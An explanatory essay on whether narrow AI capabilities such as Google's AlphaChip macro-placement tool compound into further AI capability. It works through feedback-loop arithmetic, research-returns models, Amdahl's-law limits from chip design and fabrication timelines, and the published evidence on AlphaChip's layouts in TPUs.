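# Narrow AI capabilities that compound into further capability: chip design, materials and energy

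## One-shot and compounding advantages, and how a chip is made

Some AI systems do only one kind of task well. One might control the fans and pumps of a data centre, the building that houses the computers AI runs on, and cut the cooling bill by a fifth. The saving lasts, but it does nothing to improve the control system, and once the fans run close to their best settings there is little left to save. Another system might lay out computer chips. If its layouts make for a faster chip, a new version of the system running on that chip can search through more layouts in the same time. It may then find a better layout for the next chip.

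Both systems have a narrow capability, meaning skill at one kind of task with no broad competence outside it. The cooling system gives its owner a one-shot advantage, a gain that improves the owner's position once and does not help produce the next gain. The chip system may have a compounding capability, one whose output improves the means of producing more of that same capability. It will compound only if the layout survives the rest of the design process, a factory makes the chip, and the layout system finds better layouts when it has more computing power. Many programs do not improve with more computing power. For example, a program that already finds the best answer in a minute will find the same answer in half a minute on a faster chip.

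### Reuse, accumulation and feedback

A rising curve of results is poor evidence of compounding, because processes with no feedback in them can produce the same curve.

Suppose a company uses one layout program on ten chips in a row, and each chip uses 3% less power than it would have with a human layout. This is repeated use, because the program never changes and the tenth chip would have had the same saving if the other nine had never existed.

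Independent gains can also accumulate. A data-centre operator might get 10% more work from each unit of electricity through better cooling, another 10% through better job scheduling, and another 10% by buying better chips. Together these multiply to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33, or about a third more work from the same electricity. A plot of these gains would resemble compound interest, but none of them helped to find the next, and separate teams could have made them independently.

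Feedback needs a causal link from the tool's output back to the tool. One way to test for this is to imagine that an early gain never happened. Later gains would be smaller or come later if there were feedback, but would stay the same size if they came only from repeated use or accumulation. The link can run through something other than computing power, as when a layout program improves by learning from every design it finishes. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how large a further gain each gain produces.

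*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the fullest version of the chip loop. AI takes over the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips make the AI more capable, and it then does better chip research. In the paper's central example, AI automates *all* the cognitive work in those research departments. A layout tool does one step of that work, so the paper's argument does not establish that a layout tool would produce the same loop.

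Money makes it harder to separate one-shot advantages from compounding ones. OpenAI (2026) describes its business as a flywheel in which more efficient computing leads to better models, better models lead to better products, and the revenue pays for the next generation of computing. By that reasoning, nearly any saving eventually feeds back, even a lower cooling bill, since the operator can spend the money on chips. But the cooling controller itself improves almost not at all as a result. A compounding capability is defined as one where the *same* capability improves, so a gain that contributes only cash doesn't qualify.

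### From an idea to a finished design

How much a chip-design tool contributes to further AI capability depends on the steps between a better layout and a working computer. Engineers do most of the design work with electronic design automation (EDA) software from companies such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

Architects first decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will move between them. Engineers then write the logic at register-transfer level (RTL), in code that specifies which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. They often use ready-made blocks from other firms to save time. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them but not where they go on the chip.

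Physical design sets the positions of the components and wires. *OpenLayout* (2026), which presents an open platform for comparing layout tools, divides this stage into five steps. Floorplanning splits the silicon into regions and fixes where signals enter and leave. Power planning lays out the grid of wires that carries current. Placement gives every component a legal location, with short wires and no crowding. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal to all parts of the chip at nearly the same time. Routing then runs the remaining wires through the layers of metal.

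Macro placement decides where a chip's large blocks, such as memories, go. It is part of both floorplanning and placement, and AlphaChip, Google's learned layout system, does this task. Macro placement's influence is larger than its share of the work because each design step constrains the next. If the large blocks are badly placed, the wires between them become long and crowded, and careful routing can only partly make up for it.

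Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity the chip draws, how fast it runs, and how much silicon it occupies. Area affects the cost of making the chip. Improving one of the three often worsens another, so engineers repeat placement and routing many times. A full pass through the EDA tools takes months even for large teams, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting a design's quality from its code.

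Verification runs alongside all of this. Engineers simulate the logic on test programs, check that signals arrive on time, and check the layout against the factory's rules. After these checks, they send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the chip-design startup Verkor, notes that estimates often put verification at more than half of total spending. Verification gets this much because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can patch a circuit already etched in silicon.

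Even so, only 14% of chip projects in a 2024 industry survey had working silicon at the first attempt, and 75% ran late (cited in Wang 2026, *Between Spark and Silicon*). The exact figures deserve some caution because respondents reported on themselves and a vendor sponsored the survey.

These proportions limit how much time a narrow tool can save. The limit is known as Amdahl's law. If one part of a job takes a fraction *p* of the total time, and a tool makes that part *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

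1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose verification takes half of the time as well as half of the money. Then a tool that reduced every other step to nothing would only double the pace. If macro placement takes two weeks of a two-year project, a tool that does it instantly saves about 2%.

Wang applies similar reasoning to AI that writes RTL. Synopsys has reported reaching validated RTL up to fifty times faster in one selected workflow, but this does not measure how much sooner a chip arrives. An AI agent can even slow a project down by producing more candidate designs than engineers and their simulators can check.

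A layout tool that doesn't shorten the design schedule may still contribute a great deal to the feedback loop if the chips it lays out run faster.

### From a finished design to a running model

Fabrication is slow because it is repetitive. IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* describes a central cycle in which a silicon wafer is coated with a light-sensitive polymer, exposed to ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, developed, and then etched or implanted in the areas the pattern leaves open. An advanced wafer may go through this cycle 80 times or more. The trade site EMSNow puts fabrication at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 for advanced processes, with about six more weeks for assembly, testing and packaging. ECIA, an industry association, gives a similar range, from 12 weeks to more than six months.

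For AI chips, packaging usually means mounting the processor beside stacks of fast memory, so that it spends less time idle waiting for data. The packaged chips then go onto boards, the boards into racks, and the racks into a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them.

The chips there do one of two jobs, training or inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast body of examples until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The two jobs put different demands on hardware, and so do the phases within inference. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that reading a prompt takes mostly arithmetic, while the speed of writing the reply depends more on how fast data can move in and out of memory. Whether one chip is better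 than another therefore depends on the task.

OpenAI's first chip of its own, Jalapeño, is designed for inference rather than training new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). An inference chip can still contribute to a feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues observe that more computing power for inference lets a developer run more copies of the same AI at once. If the AI does research, running more copies is like hiring more researchers.

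OpenAI counts nine months from Jalapeño's initial design to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months, starting from the first hiring for the team in mid-2024, which puts tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. On that schedule, the wait after tape-out is longer than the nine months of design, and the project takes around two and a half years from first hire to first use.

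That is an ordinary span for the industry. According to Krishna and colleagues, bringing a leading-edge chip to market usually takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would then need about 12 months to print as many new AI chips as already exist, though a developer could equip one large training run sooner. Training a leading model adds about three months. An improvement that requires a new chip therefore takes roughly two to four years to result in a newly trained model, while an improvement to AI software can skip every step except training.

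No single company performs every step. For Jalapeño, OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. All three depend on the EDA vendors, the chip factory and the makers of the factory's machines. A firm that has only a superb layout tool has to buy or negotiate access to every other step before it benefits.

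### Why AI safety researchers ask

One proposal for making AI safer is to keep it narrow. A system that only lays out chips or only predicts the properties of materials has no ability to deceive people or make plans about the wider world. When the chip system fails, it produces a bad layout, which engineers can check. On this view, society could have many of the benefits of AI without building general systems whose behaviour nobody knows how to guarantee.

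The argument deals mainly with what the narrow system itself might do, and much less with how its output is used. A chip designed with a harmless layout tool may train a general model as readily as it forecasts the weather, so a compounding tool could hasten the systems that the proposal is meant to avoid. And if one owner keeps the gains and uses them to make further gains, that owner could get far ahead of everyone else without building a general AI.

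The length of the chain makes the second worry less serious. Davidson and colleagues expect that an explosion in AI software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company. A loop that also runs through chip technology would spread power more widely, because it would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Long lags also give rivals and governments time to notice. None of this does much to reduce the first worry, since chips available to everyone are also available to developers of general AI.

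General models are also starting to do narrow chip-design work. In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño. A policy of keeping chip-design tools narrow would have to account for general systems that already do part of the job.

### Five questions for any case

To place a real tool somewhere between the cooling controller and the self-improving chip designer, one has to ask five things about it.

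1. How large is the gain? The fair comparison is with the best existing method, and the place to measure is the finished product. A large gain on an early estimate may shrink by the time engineers have routed the wires and checked the timing.
2. What does the gain improve? A tool may save engineers' time, make a chip faster, or reduce the electricity it draws. These enter the chain at different points, and some of them never reach the tool.
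3. How long is the time lag, meaning the time between a gain and its first effect on the next round of improvement? Two tools with equal gains per round will end up far apart if one completes a round in three months and the other in three years.
4. Does the gain improve the tool? The deletion test applies here: without the early gain, would the later ones have been smaller or slower to arrive?
5. Who else obtains it? An EDA vendor sells to competing chip designers, and a contract factory prints chips for all of them. A gain that spreads this way can still compound across the industry as a whole, while leaving its inventor with no lead at all.

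## When a gain feeds its own growth: the arithmetic

A tool can pass the deletion test and still have a loop too weak to matter. For example, a faster chip might let a layout program find a layout that is a hundredth of a percent better. The early gain has enlarged a later one, but by a negligible amount. The loop matters only if the later gain is a substantial fraction of the earlier one.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a strong loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

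Good's intelligence explosion would not follow if each machine improved on the last by less than before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore treats the explosion as a quantitative question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to develop faster computers or better algorithms. This question also makes sense for a program that only lays out chips, whereas Good's argument needs a machine that is better than people at everything.

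### Adding up the rounds

Yudkowsky introduces the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A burst of neutrons dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1.

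The same letter can stand for a tool's return per cycle, the size of the next gain that a gain produces, as a fraction of itself, after one trip round the loop. Suppose a layout program makes a chip 10% faster and *k* is 0.2. Running on the faster chip, the program finds a further 2%. That leads to another 0.4%, then 0.08%, and so on:

10% + 2% + 0.4% + 0.08% + … = 12.5%

There is a short way to get the total. Everything after the first gain *g* is *k* times the whole sum, so the total *T* satisfies *T* = *g* + *kT*, which gives

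*T* = *g* / (1 − *k*)

for any *k* below 1. (Successive gains really multiply, which would make the total 12.8%, but adding is close enough while the gains are small.)

So this loop gives a one-time advantage plus a small bonus from feedback, and nearly all of that bonus arrives within three rounds. A rival program with a first gain of 13% and no feedback would do better.

| *k* | First four gains | Total after endless rounds |
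|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 0, 0, 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 10%, 2%, 0.4%, 0.08% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% | no limit |

At a *k* of 1, each round makes the chip another 10% faster, so its speed grows exponentially, doubling about every seven rounds. Above 1, the gains themselves grow. With a *k* of 1.2, the tenth gain is more than 50%. No real process can keep growing like that for ever, but it could grow a great deal before something stopped it.

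Yudkowsky sets out a case for each regime. The case for a *k* below 1, an "intelligence fizzle", is that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step of improvement. The case for a *k* slightly above 1 is that the world economy, in which clever people reinvest what they produce, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. The case for a much higher *k* is that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large step towards the human brain, and that people have never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their own neurons, the way an AI could speed up its own hardware. The first argument applies most directly to chip layout, which is a search through a vast number of possible arrangements.

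A real loop has several links. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives each link an elasticity, the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. As an invented example, suppose a 10% better layout makes the whole chip only 5% faster, because the chip also spends time waiting for memory. That link has an elasticity of 0.5. The layout program can then try 5% more layouts in the same time, an elasticity of 1. If trying 10% more layouts improves the best one by 1%, the last elasticity is 0.1. The loop's strength is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05, so a first gain of 10% grows to about 10.5%.

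### What economists assume about research

The sum over rounds takes *k* as given. To estimate it for a whole technology, economists use a model of research that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of the technology, for instance how much computing power a dollar buys, and let *R* be the amount of research going into it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

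where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the usual nicknames for the two effects, "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

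For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. If research grows by 1% a year, the technology then grows by λ/β percent a year. The ratio λ/β is the research returns, *r*. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define it as the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of all the research input it has ever received.

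Now suppose AI does all of the research. With a fixed budget for computing, twice as much computing power per dollar runs twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and each improvement speeds up the next. If *r* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

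(*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β. That quantity passes 1 at the same point, but its other values are not comparable.)

### When the tool does only part of the research

A layout program does a small part of the research behind better chips. To allow for this, split the research input in two:

*R* = *H*^(1 − *s*) × *A*^*s*

Here *H* is everything that people contribute, which stays fixed, and *s* is the tool's share. (It has nothing to do with the *s* in the earlier formula for Amdahl's law, which was a speed-up.) A share of 0.1 means that 10% more work from the tool raises total research input by about 1%. Substituting this into the model gives

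growth rate of *A* = *c* × *H*^(λ(1 − *s*)) × *A*^(λ*s* − β)

Since *H* does not change, everything depends on the last exponent. It is positive when λ*s* is greater than β, and dividing by β turns this into

*s* × *r* > 1

The product *s* × *r* equals *k* from the previous calculation. If an outside improvement raises computing power by 1%, research input rises by *s* percent, which eventually raises the technology by *r* × *s* percent. The two calculations therefore give the same threshold.

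For computer hardware, Davidson and colleagues put *r* at about 5, meaning that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has recently produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They take the figure from a model of AI progress that Davidson wrote in 2023 for Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. With an *r* of 5, the tool's share has to exceed 1/5.

That is a large share for a narrow tool, because hardware research includes chip architecture, verification, transistor physics, new materials, the machines that print the circuits and factory operations. Suppose macro placement makes up 2% of chip design work, and design makes up half of hardware research. Then *s* is 0.01 and *k* is 0.05. A tool would need an *s* twenty times as large to reach the threshold.

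The threshold of 0.2 also depends on several assumptions, and most of them favour the tool.

The figure of 5 covers physical experiments as well as thinking. Hardware researchers etch test wafers and buy expensive equipment, and these inputs grew along with the number of researchers. If thinking accounts for 60% of the total, as Davidson and colleagues assume, *r* for thinking alone is about 3. A program that contributes only thinking would then have to supply a third of the thinking in hardware research, which is still a fifth of the total input.

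The tool's contribution may not rise in proportion to computing power either. If it rises only with the square root of computing power, so that four times the computing power doubles it, the required share rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the tool gains only a fixed amount from each doubling, as in the fizzle argument, no share is enough for long.

The most generous assumption is probably that the whole field's *r* applies to the part the tool works on. The five doublings came from smaller transistors, better architectures and better factories together. The estimate doesn't imply that doubling the effort on layout, with no progress elsewhere, would bring five doublings of anything.

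The condition also leaves out other loops. A tool that falls short by itself can still add to a stronger loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields that improve one another and also bring in money for more research. In one simple simulation, complete automation of software research with only 5% automation in other fields leads to runaway growth within six years. That result depends mostly on software research, so it is weak evidence that a narrow chip tool could produce such growth alone. But it does mean that a small contribution could matter if another loop were already close to the threshold.

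General AI research may be moving towards the point where progress speeds up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for this to happen, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of what AI models can do, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising.

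### Why Moore's law needed more and more researchers

An *r* of 5 may seem surprising given the history of chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It found the same pattern across many industries and firms, with research effort rising and each researcher's productivity falling. This looks like evidence that a chip loop would die out.

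In fact the 18-fold rise is compatible with an *r* of about 5. From 1971 to 2011, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors grew 18 times while the computing power of a chip grew about a million times. Eighteen-fold growth is a little over four doublings, and a millionfold growth is about twenty, so each doubling of investment went with nearly five doublings of computing power. (The article describes this as a "five times increase" for each doubling, which must be a slip. Four fivefold increases make only 625.)

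Ideas did get harder to find, so β is above zero in the model. But companies needed only about four doublings of research to get twenty doublings of computing power. If the number of researchers had instead risen in proportion to the power of the chips, roughly as full automation would allow, it would have grown a millionfold and progress would have sped up enormously.

The history of Moore's law also shows that a tool with a small *s* adds little to research input. Suppose human research had stayed at its 1971 level while chips improved a millionfold, raising the tool's contribution by the same factor. With an *s* of 0.01, total research input would have grown by a factor of only 1,000,000^0.01, or about 1.15, but keeping Moore's law on schedule took a factor of 18. With an *s* of 0.2, it would have grown by a factor of about 16, nearly enough to keep the pace steady without hiring anyone.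 This history therefore gives almost the same threshold as the algebra.

Davidson and colleagues expect *r* to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements and chips approach physical limits. They start from 3 for thinking alone and double it to 6, because better chips can also be used to train a more capable AI researcher. They then lower it to about 4 to account for the improvements already used up, and somewhat further to give weight to experts who think current chipmaking methods are close to their limits. They call the essay a rough research note, and these adjustments are informed guesses.

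The doubling to 6 is doubtful for a narrow tool. It applies only if a larger training run makes the tool better at its task, and a layout program may already be close to the best layout it can find. Any fall in *r* also raises the share of research the tool must supply. If the return to all hardware research dropped from 5 to 2, that share would be half. At an *r* of 1, even complete automation would give only steady exponential growth.

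### Inputs that cannot replace each other

The formula for splitting research between people and a tool also makes the generous assumption that more of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Under that assumption, a good enough layout program could replace missing verification engineers, which it can't do in a real project.

If a chip project lasts 78 weeks, four of them spent on layout, a tool that removes the layout step entirely cuts the project to 74 weeks. That makes it about 5% faster (78/74 ≈ 1.05). By Amdahl's law, no layout tool could speed up the project by more than this.

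The formula for *R* gives much larger numbers for the same step. With a share of 4/78, or about 0.05, a tool that became a thousand times faster would raise research input by 43%, and one that became a million times faster would double it. These numbers are larger because the formula assumes that faster layout can make up for the other 74 weeks of work. In practice, the project still has to wait for its engineers to write and verify the logic.

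The tool's share of project time also shrinks as the tool improves. Once layout is ten times faster, it takes 0.4 of the project's 74.4 weeks, or about half a percent. Making it ten times faster again saves less than three days. A tool that began above the threshold would therefore fall below it after a few rounds unless it took over other steps too. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same danger for AI research in general, where progress could speed up for a while, then slow or stall when human judgement, data or computing power for experiments runs short.

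Adding researchers runs into a related problem, because some research has to wait for the results of other research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could hold back an explosion even where past growth rates seem to predict one.

Amdahl's law limits only the time a tool can save. If the layout makes the chip 10% faster, the owner gets the full 10%, which is the first gain, *g*, in the arithmetic of rounds.

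### How long a round takes

Two loops with the same *k* can grow at very different speeds. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that the doubling was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been slightly below 1. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately with the same *k*, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

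In AI, a round of the loop takes about three months for software and years for new chips. Suppose two loops each have a *k* of 1 and gain 10% per round. The one with three-month rounds grows by 46% a year and reaches almost 100 times its starting level after twelve years. The one with three-year rounds grows by about 3% a year and is 46% above its starting level after twelve years.

Long rounds are even more of a problem for a loop with a *k* just below 1. With a *k* of 0.9, a 10% gain would eventually grow to 100%, but reaching 90% would take 22 rounds, or 66 years at three years a round. In the weaker example, with a *k* of 0.2, the second gain of 2% would still arrive three years after the first. By then chip companies would have brought out much faster chips for other reasons, and the 2% would be hard to find in the data.

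Delays also change what happens above the threshold, where *r* is greater than 1. There, the economists' equation for full automation has *A* reaching infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this comes from treating improvement as continuous. Real improvements arrive in rounds. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

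Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds kept getting shorter. The paper illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI takes over the research that keeps computers improving, and whenever computers become twice as fast, so do the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the endless series of doublings is over after four years.

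That model assumes that faster thinking shortens every part of a round, but faster thinking would do little to speed up a chip factory. Suppose a round takes 24 months of research and design followed by 6 months of fabrication and packaging, and the research and design time halves with every round. The rounds then last 30 months, 18, 12, 9 and 7.5, and never fall below 6. Doubling chip speed every six months would be far faster than anything in the industry's history, but it would require an AI that did all the research and design. A layout tool that removed four weeks of work would shorten the first round from 30 months to about 29, and no later version could remove any more.

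## AlphaChip: how Google's learned chip layout works and what was claimed

Google has used AlphaChip, its macro placement program, on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) since 2020. These AI chips train and run models such as Gemini. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), AlphaChip's creators, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, predicted a "symbiotic relationship" in which AI shortens chip design and better chips speed up AI. They published an improved version in *Nature* in June 2021.

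### Placing macros one at a time

Engineers divide a TPU into dozens of blocks, and AlphaChip lays out one at a time. A block contains macros, such as memories, and up to millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates.

AlphaChip treats the block's netlist as a graph, with a point for each component and a line for each connection. Millions of cells would be too many to handle, so a separate program first groups them into a few thousand clusters. AlphaChip places components on a grid, which averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns in the 2020 experiments. There are about 10^295 ways to arrange 100 macros on a grid of 900 squares, ignoring overlaps.

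Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the next stage to a game such as Go or chess. AlphaChip places the macros roughly from largest to smallest, because a large macro left until the end might not fit anywhere. For each macro, a graph neural network, which processes points and their connections, summarises the circuit and the macro's position in it. A second network, the policy, turns that summary into a probability for every square where the macro would fit. AlphaChip picks a square, puts the macro there and moves on to the next macro.

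Once all the macros are placed, an older technique called force-directed placement arranges the clusters of cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together and pushes overlapping components apart.

Only then does AlphaChip receive a score. The ideal score would come from commercial EDA software, but that takes many hours per layout, and the policy needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations in a row would take 114 years. AlphaChip therefore uses a proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality:

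proxy cost = wirelength + *a* × congestion + *b* × density

Wirelength is also an estimate. For each group of connected components, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height. Congestion measures how full the wiring space is in the most crowded tenth of the squares. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. The 2020 version set a fixed limit on density and left it out of the score. The weights *a* and *b* determine how much crowding matters compared with long wires. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, so layouts with lower costs earn higher rewards.

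Suppose the canvas is a 4 × 4 grid with three macros, A, B and C. One wire joins A to B and another A to C. AlphaChip puts A in the bottom-left corner (column 1, row 1), B two squares to the right of A, and C two squares above A. The rectangle around A and B is three squares wide and one high, so the wire between them counts as 3 + 1 = 4. The wire from A to C also counts as 4, for a total of 8. The table compares this "spaced" layout with two others, using invented scores for congestion and density and setting both weights to 0.5.

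| Layout | B (column, row) | C (column, row) | Wirelength | Congestion | Density | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Spaced | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Scattered | 4, 1 | 4, 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 14.5 |

The tight layout has the shortest wires, but the spaced one wins because it leaves room for cells and wiring.

AlphaChip gets no reward for placing A or B, and a reward of −10 after placing C. One attempt isn't enough to determine which of the three macros was in the wrong place. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that tended to come before good scores become more likely. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning.

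### Practising on earlier chips

Older layout programs start from scratch on every block. AlphaChip can first train on other blocks (pre-training) and then continue training on the new block (fine-tuning). For the main results in *Nature*, the team pre-trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours.

Pre-training makes AlphaChip much faster. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics of the method, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report that on Ariane, an open-source processor, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained version reached in six. They also report that the method placed new blocks better after pre-training on a larger set of blocks.

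This suggests that the tool's gains could compound. If every new chip adds to its training data, the tool could keep improving even if computers never got faster.

There is less evidence that pre-training improves the finished chip. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper shows gains from pre-training only in running time and proxy cost, not in the measures of chip quality in its main table. They also quote Google's 2022 notes on Ariane, which described results without pre-training as "comparable or better" than the paper's results with it.

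### What the *Nature* paper reported

The paper's main claim was that AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that was "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". According to the 2020 paper, human experts using existing tools needed several weeks per block. The six hours exclude 48 hours of pre-training, but a team does this only once for many blocks. Spread over 25 blocks, pre-training adds about two hours to each.

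The main table gives results for five blocks that AlphaChip had not been trained on. The team ran each layout through commercial EDA software, so the results are measures of chip quality, not proxy costs. Lower is better on every measure. Each cell below gives the human result first and AlphaChip's second.

| Block | Worst delay (ps) | Total delay (ns) | Power (W) | Area (mm²) | Wire (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
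| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 1.681 / 1.682 | 51.1 / 51.3 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 0.830 / 0.695 | 62.9 / 59.1 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 0.870 / 0.868 | 20.7 / 20.8 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 0.948 / 0.943 | 29.2 / 28.5 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 1.481 / 1.472 | 38.0 / 36.6 |

The worst delay is how far the latest signal misses its deadline, and the total delay adds up all the misses. AlphaChip had the smaller worst delay on all five blocks, its clearest win. Its total delay was larger on three of them, so calling that result "comparable" is generous.

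The power saving averages about 3%, but most of that comes from Block 2, where AlphaChip used 12% less power and 16% less area. The saving on the other four blocks averages under 1%. The paper also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, a leading academic layout program. RePlAce produced the shortest wires on three blocks, but its worst delay was longer than AlphaChip's on all five. Other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older methods in a fair comparison.

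Five blocks is a small sample. A gain of a few percent is modest, but it is worth a lot of money on a chip that Google makes in huge numbers. Producing a layout in hours would be useful even if the layout only matched a human one.

### From TPU v5e to Ironwood

Google was already using the method by the time the *Nature* paper came out. In an update to their blog post *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) wrote that the method had gone into production for the next generation of TPUs.

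Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean later reported that Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. Google also adopted seven for Axion, a general-purpose processor for its data centres. AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2% less wire than those by Google's TPU engineers on v5e and 6.2% less on Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

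These figures are better evidence of usefulness than a test on five blocks, since a bad layout in a TPU would harm Google far more than an embarrassing research paper would. They are weaker evidence that AlphaChip's skill grew, because the rise from 10 layouts to 25 must partly reflect the TPU team's growing trust. Goldie and colleagues write that they had to work for a long time to win that trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics.

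In November 2025, Marini's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* credited AlphaChip with "superior layouts for the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood", Google's seventh-generation TPU, but did not give the number of layouts or their wirelength. Google has since announced two eighth-generation TPUs. Both run alongside Axion processors, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, so AlphaChip may contribute to those systems through the processor even if it was not used to design the TPUs.

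### The 2024 addendum and MediaTek

In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum to the paper, which introduced the name AlphaChip and gave more details of the method. One detail was that, before running AlphaChip, the team had used an initial placement, a rough layout from an earlier design step, to even out the sizes of the cell clusters. This raised the question of whether some of AlphaChip's success came from another program's layout.

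Goldie and colleagues tested the effect of the initial placement on one block of a sixth-generation TPU. Without it, the wires were about 1% shorter and the total delay was about 5% larger. They conclude that the initial placement made no real difference, and they have dropped it from Google's production process. The result fits that conclusion, though it covers only one block.

Google also released a checkpoint, a copy of the network after training on 20 TPU blocks. Other companies can fine-tune it without repeating that training, but Google kept the blocks private. To build a similar training set, a company would need blocks from its own earlier chips, which a start-up designing its first chip doesn't have.

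The best-known outside user is MediaTek, a large designer of phone chips. It extended AlphaChip for its most advanced products, including the Dimensity chips in some Samsung phones. Google DeepMind says this sped up development and improved the chips' power use, performance and area, but gives no figures. MediaTek describes combining the technique with "the industry's best practices", so even with figures it would be hard to tell how much of any gain came from AlphaChip.

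### Does the loop close?

Google's accounts suggest a loop in which better layouts improve TPUs, better TPUs train better AI, and better AI improves the layout tool. Google has published evidence for some of these links but only asserted others.

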